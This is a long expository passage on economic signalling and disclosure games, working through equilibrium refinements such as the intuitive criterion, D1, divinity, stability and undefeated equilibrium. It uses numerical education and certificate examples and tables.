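Buyers know which type to suspect when every seller wants to seem better than he is. In other settings, a type may want to be mistaken for some types but not others. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) identifies when full disclosure can be an equilibrium if observers attribute each deviation to a single type.

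They draw an arrow from one type to another whenever the former would gain if people took her for the latter. In the certificate game there is one arrow, from low to high. A *worst-case type* for a message is a type who could have sent it and whom no other possible sender wants to imitate. After silence, that is the low type. Full disclosure is then an equilibrium of this kind exactly when two conditions hold:

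- every message has a worst-case type among the types who can send it;
- each type has a message of her own for which she is a worst-case type.

The first condition lets observers punish vagueness, and the second gives everyone a credible way to tell the truth. If the arrows never form a cycle, every message has a worst-case type, so only the second condition needs checking. Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers have no cycles because all their arrows point upwards. There are also no cycles for an adviser who always wants the decision maker to go slightly further than the facts warrant. She may not want to exaggerate greatly, but she never wants to understate, so the worst-case type is still the lowest one consistent with her statement.

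A message may have no worst-case type when the types' wishes to imitate one another form a cycle. For example, a card player may want to look weak when she is strong and strong when she is weak. If she refuses to show her hand, her opponent can't safely assume either type, because each wants to be taken for the other. Cycles also mean that extra evidence can undermine full disclosure. In an example with four types, Hagenbach and colleagues add a message that proves only that the sender is one of a particular three. Each of the three is a type that another of them wants to imitate, so the new message has no worst-case type, and worst-case beliefs can no longer support full disclosure.

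A belief that leaves the decision maker in doubt is sometimes a stronger punishment than one that makes him certain. Hagenbach and colleagues describe an expert who knows whether policy A or policy B is right and has a hidden bias towards one of them. All four combinations of right policy and bias are equally likely. The expert gets 1 if the decision maker adopts her favourite and −1 if he adopts the other. The decision maker gets 1 from the right policy and −1 from the wrong one. He can also keep the status quo, which might give him 0.5 and the expert −2.

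Suppose the expert says nothing about the evidence. If the decision maker attributes the silence to any single type, he picks a policy, and an expert who favours that policy but has evidence against it gains by staying silent. If he thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, he keeps the status quo, and every expert prefers to tell the truth. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium here, but only if the decision maker holds a mixed belief after silence.

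When several people hear a vague statement, sequential equilibrium restricts their beliefs more than it would restrict a single receiver's. If each of them attributes the statement to a single type, they must all choose the same type, whatever they know privately. In an online appendix, Hagenbach and colleagues extend several of their results to correlated types by using a weaker equilibrium concept, which lets the chosen type depend on what the other speakers have revealed.

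These theorems prove that a fully revealing equilibrium exists but not that it is the only one, which Milgrom's result does prove for the salesman.

### When proof costs something

Suppose that showing a certificate costs c. The low type never shows one, because it would earn her a wage of only 1. If the high type discloses, anyone who stays silent is identified as the low type and earns 1, so the high type is willing to disclose when 2 − c ≥ 1, that is, when c ≤ 1. If everyone stays silent, the wage is 1 + λ, and the high type is willing to stay silent when 2 − c ≤ 1 + λ, that is, when c ≥ 1 − λ. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria when c is between 1 − λ and 1.

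Let λ = 0.4 and c = 0.8. In one equilibrium the high type discloses, and she nets 1.2 while the low type nets 1. In another, both types stay silent and net 1.4. In a third, the high type discloses with probability 5/8. Someone who stays silent is then the high type with probability 20% and nets 1.2, the same as the high type nets by disclosing.

Assuming pessimistic beliefs cannot narrow these equilibria to one, because they leave no off-path belief to choose. Some workers are always silent, so Bayes' rule determines the market's belief about silent workers, and a certificate proves its holder's type whether or not anyone is expected to show it. There are multiple equilibria because when more high types disclose, silence looks worse to the market, which gives high types more reason to disclose.

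Smith's notes show that the same can happen with a continuum of firm values, though a distribution such as the normal leaves only one equilibrium. When there are two equilibria, every firm is at least as well off in the one with less disclosure.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists even when disclosure is costly, as long as the cost never exceeds how much more the information is worth than the worst possible news. For example, if a certificate costs the high type 0.8 and the low type nothing, both types can disclose in equilibrium if employers take silence as proof of the low type. With λ = 0.4, this equilibrium coexists with the one in which everybody is silent.

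### When the evidence may be missing

Go back to free certificates, but suppose that high types lack one half the time and that λ = 0.5. A quarter of all workers are then high types who cannot prove it. High types with a certificate show it and earn 2. Low types hide theirs. Employers who meet a silent worker calculate

π = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3,

and pay her 4/3. The worst belief about silence would be a plain mistake here, since a third of silent workers are high types. The outcome is still unique. Silence always pays more than 1, because some high types have no choice, so low types always prefer it, and their presence keeps its wage below 2.

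The idea goes back to *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which offers two theories of why managers withhold facts whose disclosure would not affect the firm's earnings. In the version that became standard, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

If high types lack evidence only 1% of the time, π falls to about 0.01, so the worst belief is a good approximation when nearly everyone has proof. With a continuum of types, though, even a little missing evidence lets many people who have evidence withhold it. If 1% of the students, chosen at random, have no transcript, Smith's formula gives a cut-off average of about 2.18, and the 9% of transcript holders who fall below it stay silent. If 10% have no transcript, the cut-off is about 2.48, and nearly a quarter of the others hide theirs.

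*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) describes a much more general pattern that holds when the sender's preferences do not depend on her type. In every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the types fall into groups ranked by payoff, and each group relies on evidence that no lower-ranked type can produce. In the certificate example, the high types with proof form the top group and get 2, and everyone else gets 4/3.

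The right explanation for silence depends on what the audience knows. When companies black out parts of contracts they have to file, Smith suggests that the reason is disclosure costs, since investors know that a company has read its own contracts. Missing evidence better explains silence about clinical trials, because outsiders cannot predict when results will arrive.

### Forced beliefs and chosen beliefs

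We can see how much freedom a modeller has by fixing an outcome and finding which beliefs about an unused signal would support it. The table uses λ = 0.4 throughout.

| Outcome | Unused signal | Probability of the high type that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Education: high type takes one unit, low type none | m units, with m between 0 and 1 | Anything up to m |
| Education: both types take 0.4 units | No education | Only 0 |
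| Free certificates: both types disclose | Silence | Only 0 |
| Certificates cost 0.8: both types stay silent | The high type's certificate | Only 1, because it is proof |

The table shows that pooling at 0.4 units and full disclosure both require employers to be certain of the low type, but it doesn't show that the modeller has more freedom to change this belief in the pooling case. If employers instead keep to the prior after every unused level of education, pooling at 0.4 is no longer an equilibrium, but the game has another equilibrium in which nobody takes any education.

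With free certificates, only one outcome is possible. Suppose employers give a silent worker a 10% chance of being the high type. Low types then stay silent to earn 1.1, while high types still disclose. Silence now occurs, but only among low types, so Bayes' rule returns the probability to zero. Pessimism about silence therefore follows from the model, whereas pessimism about a worker who skips 0.4 units of education is an assumption that needs a defence.

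## When is it reasonable to blame an unexpected signal on the worst type?

An employer who meets a worker with an unexpected amount of education can ask which type could have gained by choosing it. If only the high type could have gained, it makes little sense to believe the worker is the low type. If the low type would have accepted a lower wage to choose it than the high type, it is reasonable to suspect that the worker is the low type.

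Two tests make this idea precise. *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) introduced the *intuitive criterion*. *D1* comes from the same paper and from Banks and Sobel (1987). Both tests apply to each signal that nobody sends in a proposed equilibrium.

### The intuitive criterion

For an unused signal m, the test has two steps:

1. Work out what each type would get from m if the receiver responded in the way she likes best, among responses that are optimal under some belief. Strike out every type for whom even this is worse than her equilibrium payoff.
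2. If any types are left, require the receiver to believe that the sender is one of them. The equilibrium fails if some type would then gain from sending m, whichever of the permitted beliefs the receiver holds.

Suppose λ = 0.4 and neither type takes any education, so each nets 1.4. The worker from the earlier example then deviates by taking 0.8 units. A low type would net only 1.2 by doing this, even if employers took her for the high type, so step 1 rules out the low type. Employers must therefore conclude that the worker is the high type, who nets 1.6 by deviating, so the equilibrium fails.

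For a general prior, step 1 removes the low type when 2 − m < 1 + λ, or m > 1 − λ. The high type gains from being recognised when 2 − m/2 > 1 + λ, or m < 2(1 − λ). Any m between these limits breaks the equilibrium. With λ = 0.4, the limits are 0.6 and 1.2. Below 0.6 units the low type could also gain, so the criterion still permits the worst belief. Above 1.2 units neither type could gain, so employers' beliefs don't matter.

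Wolitzky describes the reasoning as an implicit speech. The worker with 0.8 units of education could point out that a low type would have been better off with none, however well employers received the speech, so she must be the high type. She assumes that the 1.4 she gave up was guaranteed, which critics dispute.

Kreps and Sobel note that Grossman had used the argument informally in 1981. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) extends it to games with infinitely many types. The extended version also covers contracts that only a negligible set of types offers, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after those contracts either.

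### Why two types leave one outcome

With two types, the intuitive criterion eliminates every equilibrium of the education game except the least-cost separating outcome.

In the separating equilibrium where the high type takes 1.6 units, she doesn't cut back to 1.2 because employers, holding the worst belief, would take her for a low type. But a low type with 1.2 units would net at most 0.8, less than the 1 she gets with no education. Employers therefore have to recognise a worker with 1.2 units as the high type, so the high type cuts back. The same argument applies to any amount above one unit.

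If both types choose the same education level in equilibrium, there is a higher level, m̄, at which the low type would be exactly as well off as in equilibrium if employers took her for the high type. Moving to m̄ would then raise both types' wages equally but cost the high type half as much, so she would strictly gain from choosing m̄ or slightly more. The low type wouldn't go above m̄ for any wage employers might pay, so employers have to recognise anyone just above m̄ as the high type, and the high type deviates. For example, when both types take 0.4 units of education, the low type nets 1 and m̄ is 1. The high type nets 1.2, but she could get almost 1.5 by taking just over one unit.

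The least-cost outcome passes the criterion. Either type could gain from a signal below one unit if employers took the sender for the high type, so the criterion allows employers to hold the worst belief about such a signal. Neither type could gain from a signal above one unit.

### D1 and the threshold wages

D1 compares the responses that would make each type willing to send the unexpected signal m. Suppose every response that would leave one type at least as well off as in equilibrium would make another type strictly better off. D1 then requires the receiver to give the first type no weight. In the education game, each type has a threshold wage above which she would gain from m, and employers must attribute m to the type with the lower threshold. Cho and Sobel (1990) point out in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* that D1 imposes no restriction when no type could gain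 from m.

In the least-cost outcome, the low type nets 1 and the high type nets 1.5. The low type gains from deviating to m if the wage exceeds 1 + m, and the high type gains if it exceeds 1.5 + m/2. The low type's threshold is lower for every m between 0 and 1, so D1 requires the worst belief. Milder beliefs would also deter the deviation.

In the pooling equilibrium with no education, both types get a payoff of 1 + λ. The thresholds are 1 + λ + m for the low type and 1 + λ + m/2 for the high type, so the high type's threshold is lower for every positive m. D1 therefore rules out the worst belief, even when the signal is too small for the intuitive criterion to do so.

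When both types take a positive amount p of education, the low type's threshold is 1 + λ + (m − p) and the high type's is 1 + λ + (m − p)/2. The low type is therefore easier to tempt when m is below p, and the high type when m is above p. The table shows examples with λ = 0.4.

| Equilibrium | Unused signal | Low type gains above | High type gains above | Type that D1 blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
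| High type takes 1, low type 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | Low |
| High type takes 1.6, low type 0 | 1.2 | 2.20 | 1.80 | High |
| Both take 0 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.45 | High |
| Both take 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Low |
| Both take 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.50 | High |

Pooling at 0.4 passes the test for lower signals but fails it for higher ones, because a worker who takes slightly more than 0.4 units raises her wage from 1.4 to 2 at almost no extra cost.

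The third row shows how strict D1 can be. The thresholds at 0.1 units differ by only 0.05, yet D1 requires employers to be certain that the worker is the high type. Banks and Sobel's weaker condition, *divinity*, requires them only to give the high type at least her prior probability of 0.4. The passive belief meets that requirement, and at the resulting wage of 1.4 neither type wants the 0.1 units.

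### Lower signals and higher signals

The table reflects a general rule for the education game. When some type could gain from sending an unused signal, employers under D1 attribute it to the low type if it is lower than a signal the low type uses, and to the high type if it is higher than a signal the high type uses. If all workers choose the same signal, it is therefore reasonable by this standard to be pessimistic about a worker who chooses a lower one, but not about one who chooses a higher one.

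Cho and Sobel prove the part about higher signals from single crossing. Suppose the high type uses m, and a wage at some larger m′ is high enough to tempt the low type. The low type could have copied the high type at m, so she must like m′ and its wage at least as much as m and its wage. The extra education costs the high type less, so she strictly prefers m′ at any wage that tempts the low type. The argument for lower signals is symmetric, since the low type saves more by reducing her education.

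Separating equilibria also have a gap between the two types' signals, where we have to compare the thresholds directly. In the least-cost outcome, the receiver under D1 attributes every signal in the gap to the low type. If the high type takes 1.6 units instead, the thresholds cross at 0.4 units, and D1 justifies the worst belief only for signals below that level.

Without single crossing, the rule has no basis. If education cost both types the same, any wage that made one type willing to deviate from a pooling equilibrium would make the other equally willing, and D1 would rule nothing out. Cho and Sobel note that D1 has no effect in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, where messages cost nothing.

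Single crossing can also hold for some signals and fail for others. In Milgrom and Roberts's model of limit pricing, a potential entrant draws inferences about a monopolist's costs from its output, and single crossing can fail at outputs above the full-information monopoly level. In one version of the model, the only D1 equilibrium is a pooling equilibrium that the monopolist prefers to every separating one.

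A modeller who applies D1 may still have to choose the off-path belief that matters. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) models an elite of unknown type that can provide for citizens or keep the rents. If citizens expect both types to keep the rents, D1 attributes unexpected provision to the high type. If they expect both types to provide, D1 doesn't restrict what they believe about an elite that keeps the rents. The paper assumes by convention that this elite is the low type, which agrees with a dynamic version of D1 based on future payoffs.

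### Three types

Suppose a third of workers have productivity 1, a third 1.5 and a third 2. In one equilibrium, low and middle types take no education and earn 1.25. High types take 1.125 units, just enough to stop middle types from copying them, and earn 2, netting about 1.44.

This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion. To stand out from the low types, a middle type needs a signal they would never send. Low types might send up to 0.75 units if employers could mistake them for high types, because 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, their equilibrium payoff. But if a middle type sends more than 0.75 units, employers may still believe that she is a middle type and pay her only 1.5, which leaves her with less than 1. She can't gain by separating because the criterion rules out low types only at signals they wouldn't send even for the highest possible wage, and she can count only on a wage equal to her own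 productivity.

D1 rejects the equilibrium. At 0.1 units, the thresholds are 1.35 for the low type, about 1.32 for the middle type and about 1.49 for the high type. Because the middle type's threshold is the lowest, employers must take the worker for a middle type and pay her 1.5, which gives a middle type about 1.43 instead of 1.25. Only the least-cost outcome survives D1.

A gap of 0.03 between two thresholds may seem a weak reason to reject an equilibrium. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, reach the same selection by a simpler argument. They look for deviations that can be attributed to only one set of types, because those types and no others would gain, whatever the receiver believed about which of them she faced. In the three-type example, a worker with 0.3 units who was taken for a middle type would earn 1.5. A middle type would net 1.3 and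 gain, while a low type would net 1.2 and a high type 1.35, so both would lose. The receiver can therefore attribute the deviation to the middle type without comparing thresholds. Eső and Schummer find that in monotonic signalling games, only the Riley outcome resists deviations of this kind.

### Ceilings, gaps and rare types

Cho and Sobel prove that D1 leaves one outcome with any finite number of types. In their theorem for a single signal, they assume that every type wants a higher response, better types deserve one, single crossing holds, signals and responses vary continuously, and the payoffs meet some technical conditions. If signals that lower the sender's payoff enough are available, the surviving outcome is the separating equilibrium that all types like best.

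If signals have a ceiling, however, D1 can select pooling at the ceiling. Suppose λ = 0.4 and nobody can take more than 0.3 units of education. In the only outcome that survives D1, both types take 0.3 units. D1 requires employers to attribute any smaller amount to the low type, and high types cannot stand out by taking more. This is the useless job requirement from the first section, but D1 now justifies the belief that sustains it. With a ceiling of 0.5 units, D1 selects the hybrid equilibrium in which all high types and two-thirds of low types take 0.5. Separation returns once the ceiling reaches one unit.

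The waste can be large. Cho and Sobel give an example with two kinds of education, each limited to one unit, and three equally likely types with productivities of 1, 2 and k. If k is 7, all three types take the maximum of both kinds, and D1 requires employers to treat anyone with less education as the lowest type. The lowest type spends 2 on education to earn a wage of 10/3, while employers learn nothing about workers' types.

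The uniqueness result can also fail when workers can choose from only a few levels of education. Cho and Sobel give an example with two levels, and the running example behaves the same way if λ = 0.6 and workers must choose between 0 and 1 unit. Pooling at zero gives both types 1.6. A high type would get only 1.5 with one unit, so she has no reason to deviate, though she would if a small enough amount between 0 and 1 were available. Separation is also an equilibrium, as is a hybrid in which a third of high types take one unit, and D1 allows all three.

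Cho and Sobel warn that the outcome they select depends on which types are possible but hardly on how common those types are. In the education game, adding a few workers with productivity 1.5 raises the high type's education from 1 to 1.25 units, however few they are. Cho and Sobel conclude that a modeller who isn't sure of the exact game should not be confident in predictions from refinements like D1.

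### Mistakes of every kind

Both tests draw on *strategic stability*, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986. Sequential equilibrium requires only that *some* pattern of rare mistakes justifies the off-path beliefs, whereas a stable outcome requires the game with mistakes to have an equilibrium close to the original one under *every* such pattern.

Suppose that, in the least-cost outcome, only high types ever take 0.5 units by mistake. Employers would pay 2 for 0.5 units if nobody else chose it. But low types are willing to join at any wage above 1.5, and because the mistakes are rare, a few low types are enough to bring the wage down to 1.5. At that wage low types are indifferent, while high types, who would need 1.75, stay at one unit. Nearly everyone behaves as before, so the outcome survives this pattern of mistakes.

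The pooling equilibrium with no education does not survive a similar pattern of slips. Let λ = 0.4, and suppose that only high types slip into taking 0.1 units. Low types would again join until the wage fell to 1.5. High types need only 1.45, so they would still strictly gain at 1.5, and all of them would leave the pool. No equilibrium close to the original exists. In both cases the answer depends on which type has the lower threshold, which is what D1 compares.

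Cho and Sobel show that D1 and stability select the same outcomes in almost all finite signalling games where all types rank the receiver's responses, including randomised ones, in the same way. Stability is defined only for finite games, so this result applies to the education game on a grid.

Wolitzky gives an example in which types agree about the receiver's pure responses but not about random ones. A firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker, who then chooses high, medium or low effort. A firm that doesn't hire gets zero.

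| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The worker wants to match her effort to the firm's quality. If she believes that any firm that hires is low-quality, she makes little effort, so no firm hires.

D1 accepts this equilibrium because no single type is always easier to tempt into hiring than the low-quality firm. The type most easily tempted depends on how the worker randomises: it is the high-quality firm if she mixes high and low effort, and the medium-quality firm if she mixes medium and low. But whenever the low-quality firm is willing to hire, at least one of the other two strictly prefers to. A stricter test called *never a weak best response* therefore rejects the worst belief.

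Stability is defined in terms of mistakes, but it leads us to treat deviations as deliberate. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that if we delete a strategy that is not a best reply to any equilibrium in a stable set, the set still contains a stable set of the smaller game. Suppose everyone expects both types to take no education. A low type could never have a reason to take 0.8 units, so we can delete that option for the low type. An employer who then sees 0.8 units is facing a high type.

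This kind of reasoning, which infers a player's type or intentions from what she gave up to make her move, is called *forward induction*. Kohlberg coined the term, but economists used it loosely for years. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) quotes Govindan and Wilson's 2008 remark that the literature contained no formal definition. Govindan and Wilson proposed one themselves.

### What players must believe about one another

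A forward-induction argument assumes that the receiver thinks the deviator chose her signal deliberately. An employer who attributes the unexpected signal to confusion could believe anything about the sender's type. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, identify how much the players must believe about one another for the intuitive criterion to follow.

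The central notion is *strong belief*. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain as long as the moves she observes are consistent with it. The assumptions are that everyone is rational and has initial beliefs that match a given pattern of outcomes, that everyone strongly believes this, that everyone strongly believes that as well, and so on. When an observed move contradicts the full set of assumptions, the player keeps as many levels of them as the move allows.

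They illustrate the procedure with Cho and Kreps's story of a bully who watches a stranger eat breakfast. Nine strangers in ten are surly and prefer beer, and the rest are wimps who prefer quiche. The favourite breakfast is worth 1 to a stranger, and avoiding a fight is worth 2. The bully wants to fight only wimps. In one equilibrium everybody eats quiche and nobody fights, because the bully would take a beer drinker for a wimp. Suppose that all players expect this outcome:

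- A wimp expects 3 from quiche, the most he can ever get, so he won't drink beer.
- If the bully sees someone drink beer and still thinks the stranger is rational, he concludes that the stranger is surly and leaves him alone.
- A surly stranger who anticipates this drinks beer.
- A bully who anticipates *that* cannot expect surly strangers to eat quiche, which contradicts the outcome that everyone was supposed to expect.

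Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, in finite signalling games, their assumptions are consistent with an outcome exactly when it is a *self-confirming equilibrium* that passes the iterated intuitive criterion. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players respond optimally to beliefs that agree with the outcomes they can observe. The iterated criterion repeats the elimination of types and responses until no more can be eliminated.

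These assumptions don't justify D1, because they let the receiver think that different types expect different responses. In the earlier example of a pool with no education, an employer who sees a worker with 0.1 units could suppose that low types expect a wage of 1.9 for that amount, while high types expect 1. Only low types would then deviate, and the worst belief would be correct, even though high types would deviate for a lower wage than low types would.

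Battigalli and Catonini (2022), in *The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity*, exclude such explanations by assuming that the receiver believes the sender's expectations do not depend on her type. If both types expect the same wage for 0.1 units, both gain from deviating when that wage is above 1.5, and only the high type gains when it is between 1.45 and 1.5. If this is the only deviation the employer considers, he has no reason to lower the high type's probability below 0.4, and divinity requires that he not do so. He would be certain that the worker is the high type, as D1 requires, only if he also assumed that she expected a wage between 1.45 and 1.5.

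Battigalli and Catonini offer two reasons to assume that the sender's expectations are independent of her type. She may have formed them before she learned her type, or the receiver may see no particular direction in which type would affect them. The assumption would be doubtful in the education game if able students knew more than others about how employers think.

Even with this assumption, the worst belief can survive where divinity would reject it. In Battigalli and Catonini's example, a candidate is equally likely to be good or bad, and can stop after a bachelor's degree or go on to a master's or a PhD. The employer then offers a junior, middle or senior position. In the proposed equilibrium, both types stop at the bachelor's degree, take the junior position and get a payoff of 0. The employer would also offer the junior position to a candidate with a master's.

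Any response to a master's that would tempt the bad candidate to get one would also tempt the good candidate. Divinity therefore requires the employer to believe that a candidate with a master's is good with probability at least one-half. He would then offer her the middle position, and the equilibrium would fail.

But the employer might reason that a candidate who goes beyond a bachelor's degree expects to get the position she is qualified for. A good candidate would then expect 2 from a master's and 4 from a PhD, so she would choose the PhD. A bad candidate would expect 1 from either. Only bad candidates would stop at a master's, so the employer is right to offer the junior position. Divinity and D1 don't capture this because they apply to each unused signal separately. A signal that appeals more to the good type than to the bad type can still indicate the bad type if the good type prefers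 another signal.

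## Should an equilibrium also be tested against its rivals?

The intuitive criterion and D1 change what employers believe about an unexpected signal but leave their other beliefs unchanged. Cho and Kreps credit Joseph Stiglitz with the objection that if employers start to read one signal as proof of the high type, they should also lower their opinion of workers who didn't send it. Low types will then react, and once everyone has adjusted, the deviation may no longer be worth making. Later tests address this by comparing whole equilibria with one another.

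### Stiglitz's objection

Suppose that nine workers in ten are high types and that nobody takes any education. Both types then net the wage of 1.9. Now suppose one worker takes 0.15 units of education. A low type would net at most 1.85 by doing this, so the intuitive criterion requires employers to believe the worker is a high type and pay her 2. A high type would therefore net 1.925 by deviating, so the pooling equilibrium fails the criterion.

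Haoyuan Zeng, whose *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* works through the objection in this same model, follows the story further:

1. The high types all move to 0.15 units.
2. Employers conclude that anyone without education is a low type, and they pay her 1.
3. Low types would net 1.85 by copying the high types, so they move to 0.15 units too.
4. With everyone at 0.15 units, employers pay 1.9 there. The high type nets 1.825, less than the 1.9 she started with.

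A high type who foresaw this would not have deviated. The criterion combines two beliefs: that a worker with 0.15 units is certainly a high type, and that a worker with none is a high type with probability 0.9. Both can be right only if hardly any high types deviate.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that they have exactly this case in mind. As Kreps and Sobel put it, the argument treats players as able to "have" their equilibrium payoffs, so a deviation is a reasoned attempt to do better. If one worker takes 0.15 units of education in a market where everybody expects none, her choice doesn't change what employers think of the other workers. They still earn 1.9, so low types have no reason to follow her. If the other high types follow her and the pool collapses, that is hardly evidence for the pooling equilibrium.

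Kreps and Sobel acknowledge that the reply has a weak point, since nobody can take an equilibrium's payoffs for granted if the equilibrium itself is suspect. The reply also gives no reason to expect the least-cost separating outcome. Stiglitz's chain ends with everyone at 0.15 units, and the same steps would then push that pool higher.

The objection matters most when high types are common. In the least-cost outcome, the low type nets 1 and the high type 1.5, whatever the prior. Pooling at zero gives both types 1 + λ. The low type always prefers the pool, and the high type prefers it when λ exceeds one half. Above that point, the intuitive criterion and D1 reject the pool in favour of the least-cost outcome, which both types like less, while employers break even in both.

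### Beliefs that fit the types who gain

Grossman and Perry (1986), in *Perfect sequential equilibrium*, proposed a test that allows several types to deviate together. Their players choose "metastrategies", which specify an action for every belief a player might hold. These plans determine how the game would continue if the receiver held a different belief after an unused signal.

In a signalling game, the test works as follows. Pick an unused signal and a set of types, and suppose the receiver believes that exactly those types send it, in proportion to their shares of the population. If exactly those types would gain from the receiver's response, the equilibrium fails. (A type who is indifferent may deviate with some probability, and the receiver's belief then has to reflect that.)

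No equilibrium of the education game passes when λ exceeds one half. With two types, every equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion also fails this test, because the high type would gain from a deviation that identified her, and the low type wouldn't gain from it even if employers took her for the high type. That leaves only the least-cost outcome, which fails because both types can gain by deviating together. If λ = 0.9 and employers believe that both types take 0.1 units, they pay 1.9, so the low type nets 1.8 instead of 1, and the high type nets 1.85 instead of 1.5. In general, both types gain from any positive amount below 2λ − 1. When λ is one half or less, no such amount exists and the least-cost outcome passes.

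Eső and Schummer object to the assumption about proportions. In their example, half of a firm's employees have a talent for numbers, and nobody expects any employee to get an MBA. Without one, each employee's payoff is 2. The firm can respond to an MBA in three ways:

| Firm's response to an MBA | When the firm would choose it | Payoff to a quantitative employee | Payoff to any other employee |
|---|---|---|---|
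| Make her chief financial officer | It is sure she is quantitative | 5 | 0 |
| Make her head of human resources | It is sure she is not | 0 | 1 |
| Keep her in her job with a raise | It thinks the two equally likely | 3 | 3 |

The prospect of being assigned to human resources deters everyone from getting an MBA, and this equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, D1 and even strategic stability. It fails Grossman and Perry's test in two ways. Quantitative employees gain from getting MBAs if the firm thinks that only they do so, and both types gain if the firm thinks that both do. Eső and Schummer find the second explanation for an MBA inconsistent, because a firm that accepts it has to ignore the first.

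Their own test for *credible deviations* avoids the problem because every member of the set must gain, whatever the receiver believes about which member she faces. Quantitative employees qualify on their own, but the two types together don't, because the firm might send an MBA to human resources.

Dropping the assumption about proportions restores existence in the education game but brings back Stiglitz's objection. At λ = 0.9, the two types can no longer upset the least-cost outcome by moving together to 0.1 units, because employers might take the worker for a low type and pay her 1. The high type can still break the pool at zero on her own. Eső and Schummer mention the objection and present their concept as a way to detect a weakness in an equilibrium, not as a standalone method of prediction.

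### Only another equilibrium counts

In Stiglitz's story, the deviation to 0.15 units looks attractive until everyone has adjusted to it. One remedy is to consider only deviations that belong to some other equilibrium, where everyone has adjusted already. Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, do this with their concept of *undefeated equilibrium*. A rival equilibrium defeats the original one if some signal meets these conditions:

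- nobody sends it in the original, but some types send it in the rival;
- each of those types is at least as well off in the rival, and one of them is better off;
- the receiver's belief about the signal in the original does not match the types who would send it in the rival.

Pooling at zero survives this test when λ = 0.9. For example, employers can interpret 0.15 units through the equilibrium in which everybody takes 0.15, but the high type nets only 1.825 there, less than she gets by pooling at zero. Whenever λ exceeds one half, every other equilibrium gives both types less than the pool at zero. The test therefore allows employers to hold the worst belief about a worker with 0.15 units, although the passive belief is also enough to deter her.

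The least-cost outcome fails this test when λ = 0.9. The pool at zero can't defeat it directly, because low types already take no education in the least-cost outcome, so zero is not an unused signal. The rival has to be a pool at a small positive amount, such as 0.1 units, which gives low types 1.8 and high types 1.85. To sustain the least-cost outcome, employers must give a worker with 0.1 units at most a 10% chance of being the high type, but in the rival they give her a 90% chance. The rival therefore defeats the least-cost outcome, although the pool at zero defeats the rival in turn.

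When λ is below one half, the result reverses. The high type nets 1.5, which is more than 1 + λ, by taking one unit in the least-cost outcome, so that outcome defeats the pool. At exactly one half, neither defeats the other.

Streb (2018), in *Credible signals*, derives a similar requirement from Milgrom and Roberts's model of limit pricing. He sees no reason for any incumbent to send a separating signal if a potential entrant's prior already keeps it out. He compares his rule with the German constitution, which lets parliament remove a government only by electing a successor, whereas in the Weimar Republic a vote of no confidence was enough. Streb's condition also selects pooling in Spence's model for some parameter values. Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, applies undefeated equilibrium to a version where signalling improves the match between workers and jobs, and finds that the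 likelihood of pooling and of wasteful signalling depends on the share of able workers. In Schmidt and Buell's (2014) *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, which reports an experiment on firms and outside investors, undefeated equilibrium described people's choices better than the intuitive criterion did.

The test requires an unused signal, so it can miss cases where everyone would prefer another equilibrium. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and only two levels of education, both types prefer pooling at zero to the separating and hybrid equilibria. But those two equilibria use both levels, so no other equilibrium can defeat them.

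### Persuasiveness

Zeng drops the requirement that the signal be unused. Take an equilibrium and a rival, and pick a signal that some types send in the rival. The rival is *more persuasive* if at least one of these types strictly prefers it and all of them would switch to it. Some may prefer the original, as long as they would still switch one after another, as silent sellers do when disclosure unravels. Once the types who prefer the rival have switched, the receiver thinks less well of those who remain, so the next type does at least as well by switching too. An equilibrium is *most persuasive* if it is more persuasive than every other equilibrium that gives the sender different payoffs.

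In the two-type game, the choice between equilibria depends on what the employer infers when a worker has no education. The worker could be a low type, as in the least-cost outcome, or an average worker, as in the pool. At λ = 0.9 both types prefer the pool, so Zeng argues that the employer should expect it and pay 1.9. Persuasiveness selects pooling at zero when λ is at least one half and least-cost separation when λ is lower. At exactly one half the high type is indifferent, so the low type's preference for pooling decides the outcome. The same reasoning selects pooling in the example with only two levels of education.

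The tests disagree about the education game only when high types are in the majority:

| Test | Survives at λ = 0.4 | Survives at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive criterion and D1 | Least-cost separation | Least-cost separation |
| Credible deviations | Least-cost separation | Least-cost separation |
| Perfect sequential equilibrium | Least-cost separation | Nothing |
| Undefeated equilibrium | Least-cost separation | Pooling at zero |
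| Persuasiveness | Least-cost separation | Pooling at zero |

With three types, undefeated equilibrium and persuasiveness can give different results. Zeng borrows an example from Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite in which workers have productivity 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. The cost of education is again the amount of education divided by productivity.

| Equilibrium | Education of the low, middle and high types | Payoffs of the low, middle and high types |
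|---|---|---|
| Least-cost separation | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Pooling at zero | 0, 0, 0 | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 |
| Middle and high types pool | 0, 1.69, 1.69 | 1, 1.85, 2.13 |

(The paper prints 1.1 units for the last equilibrium, but low types would copy the others at that level, and the payoffs it reports fit 1.69.)

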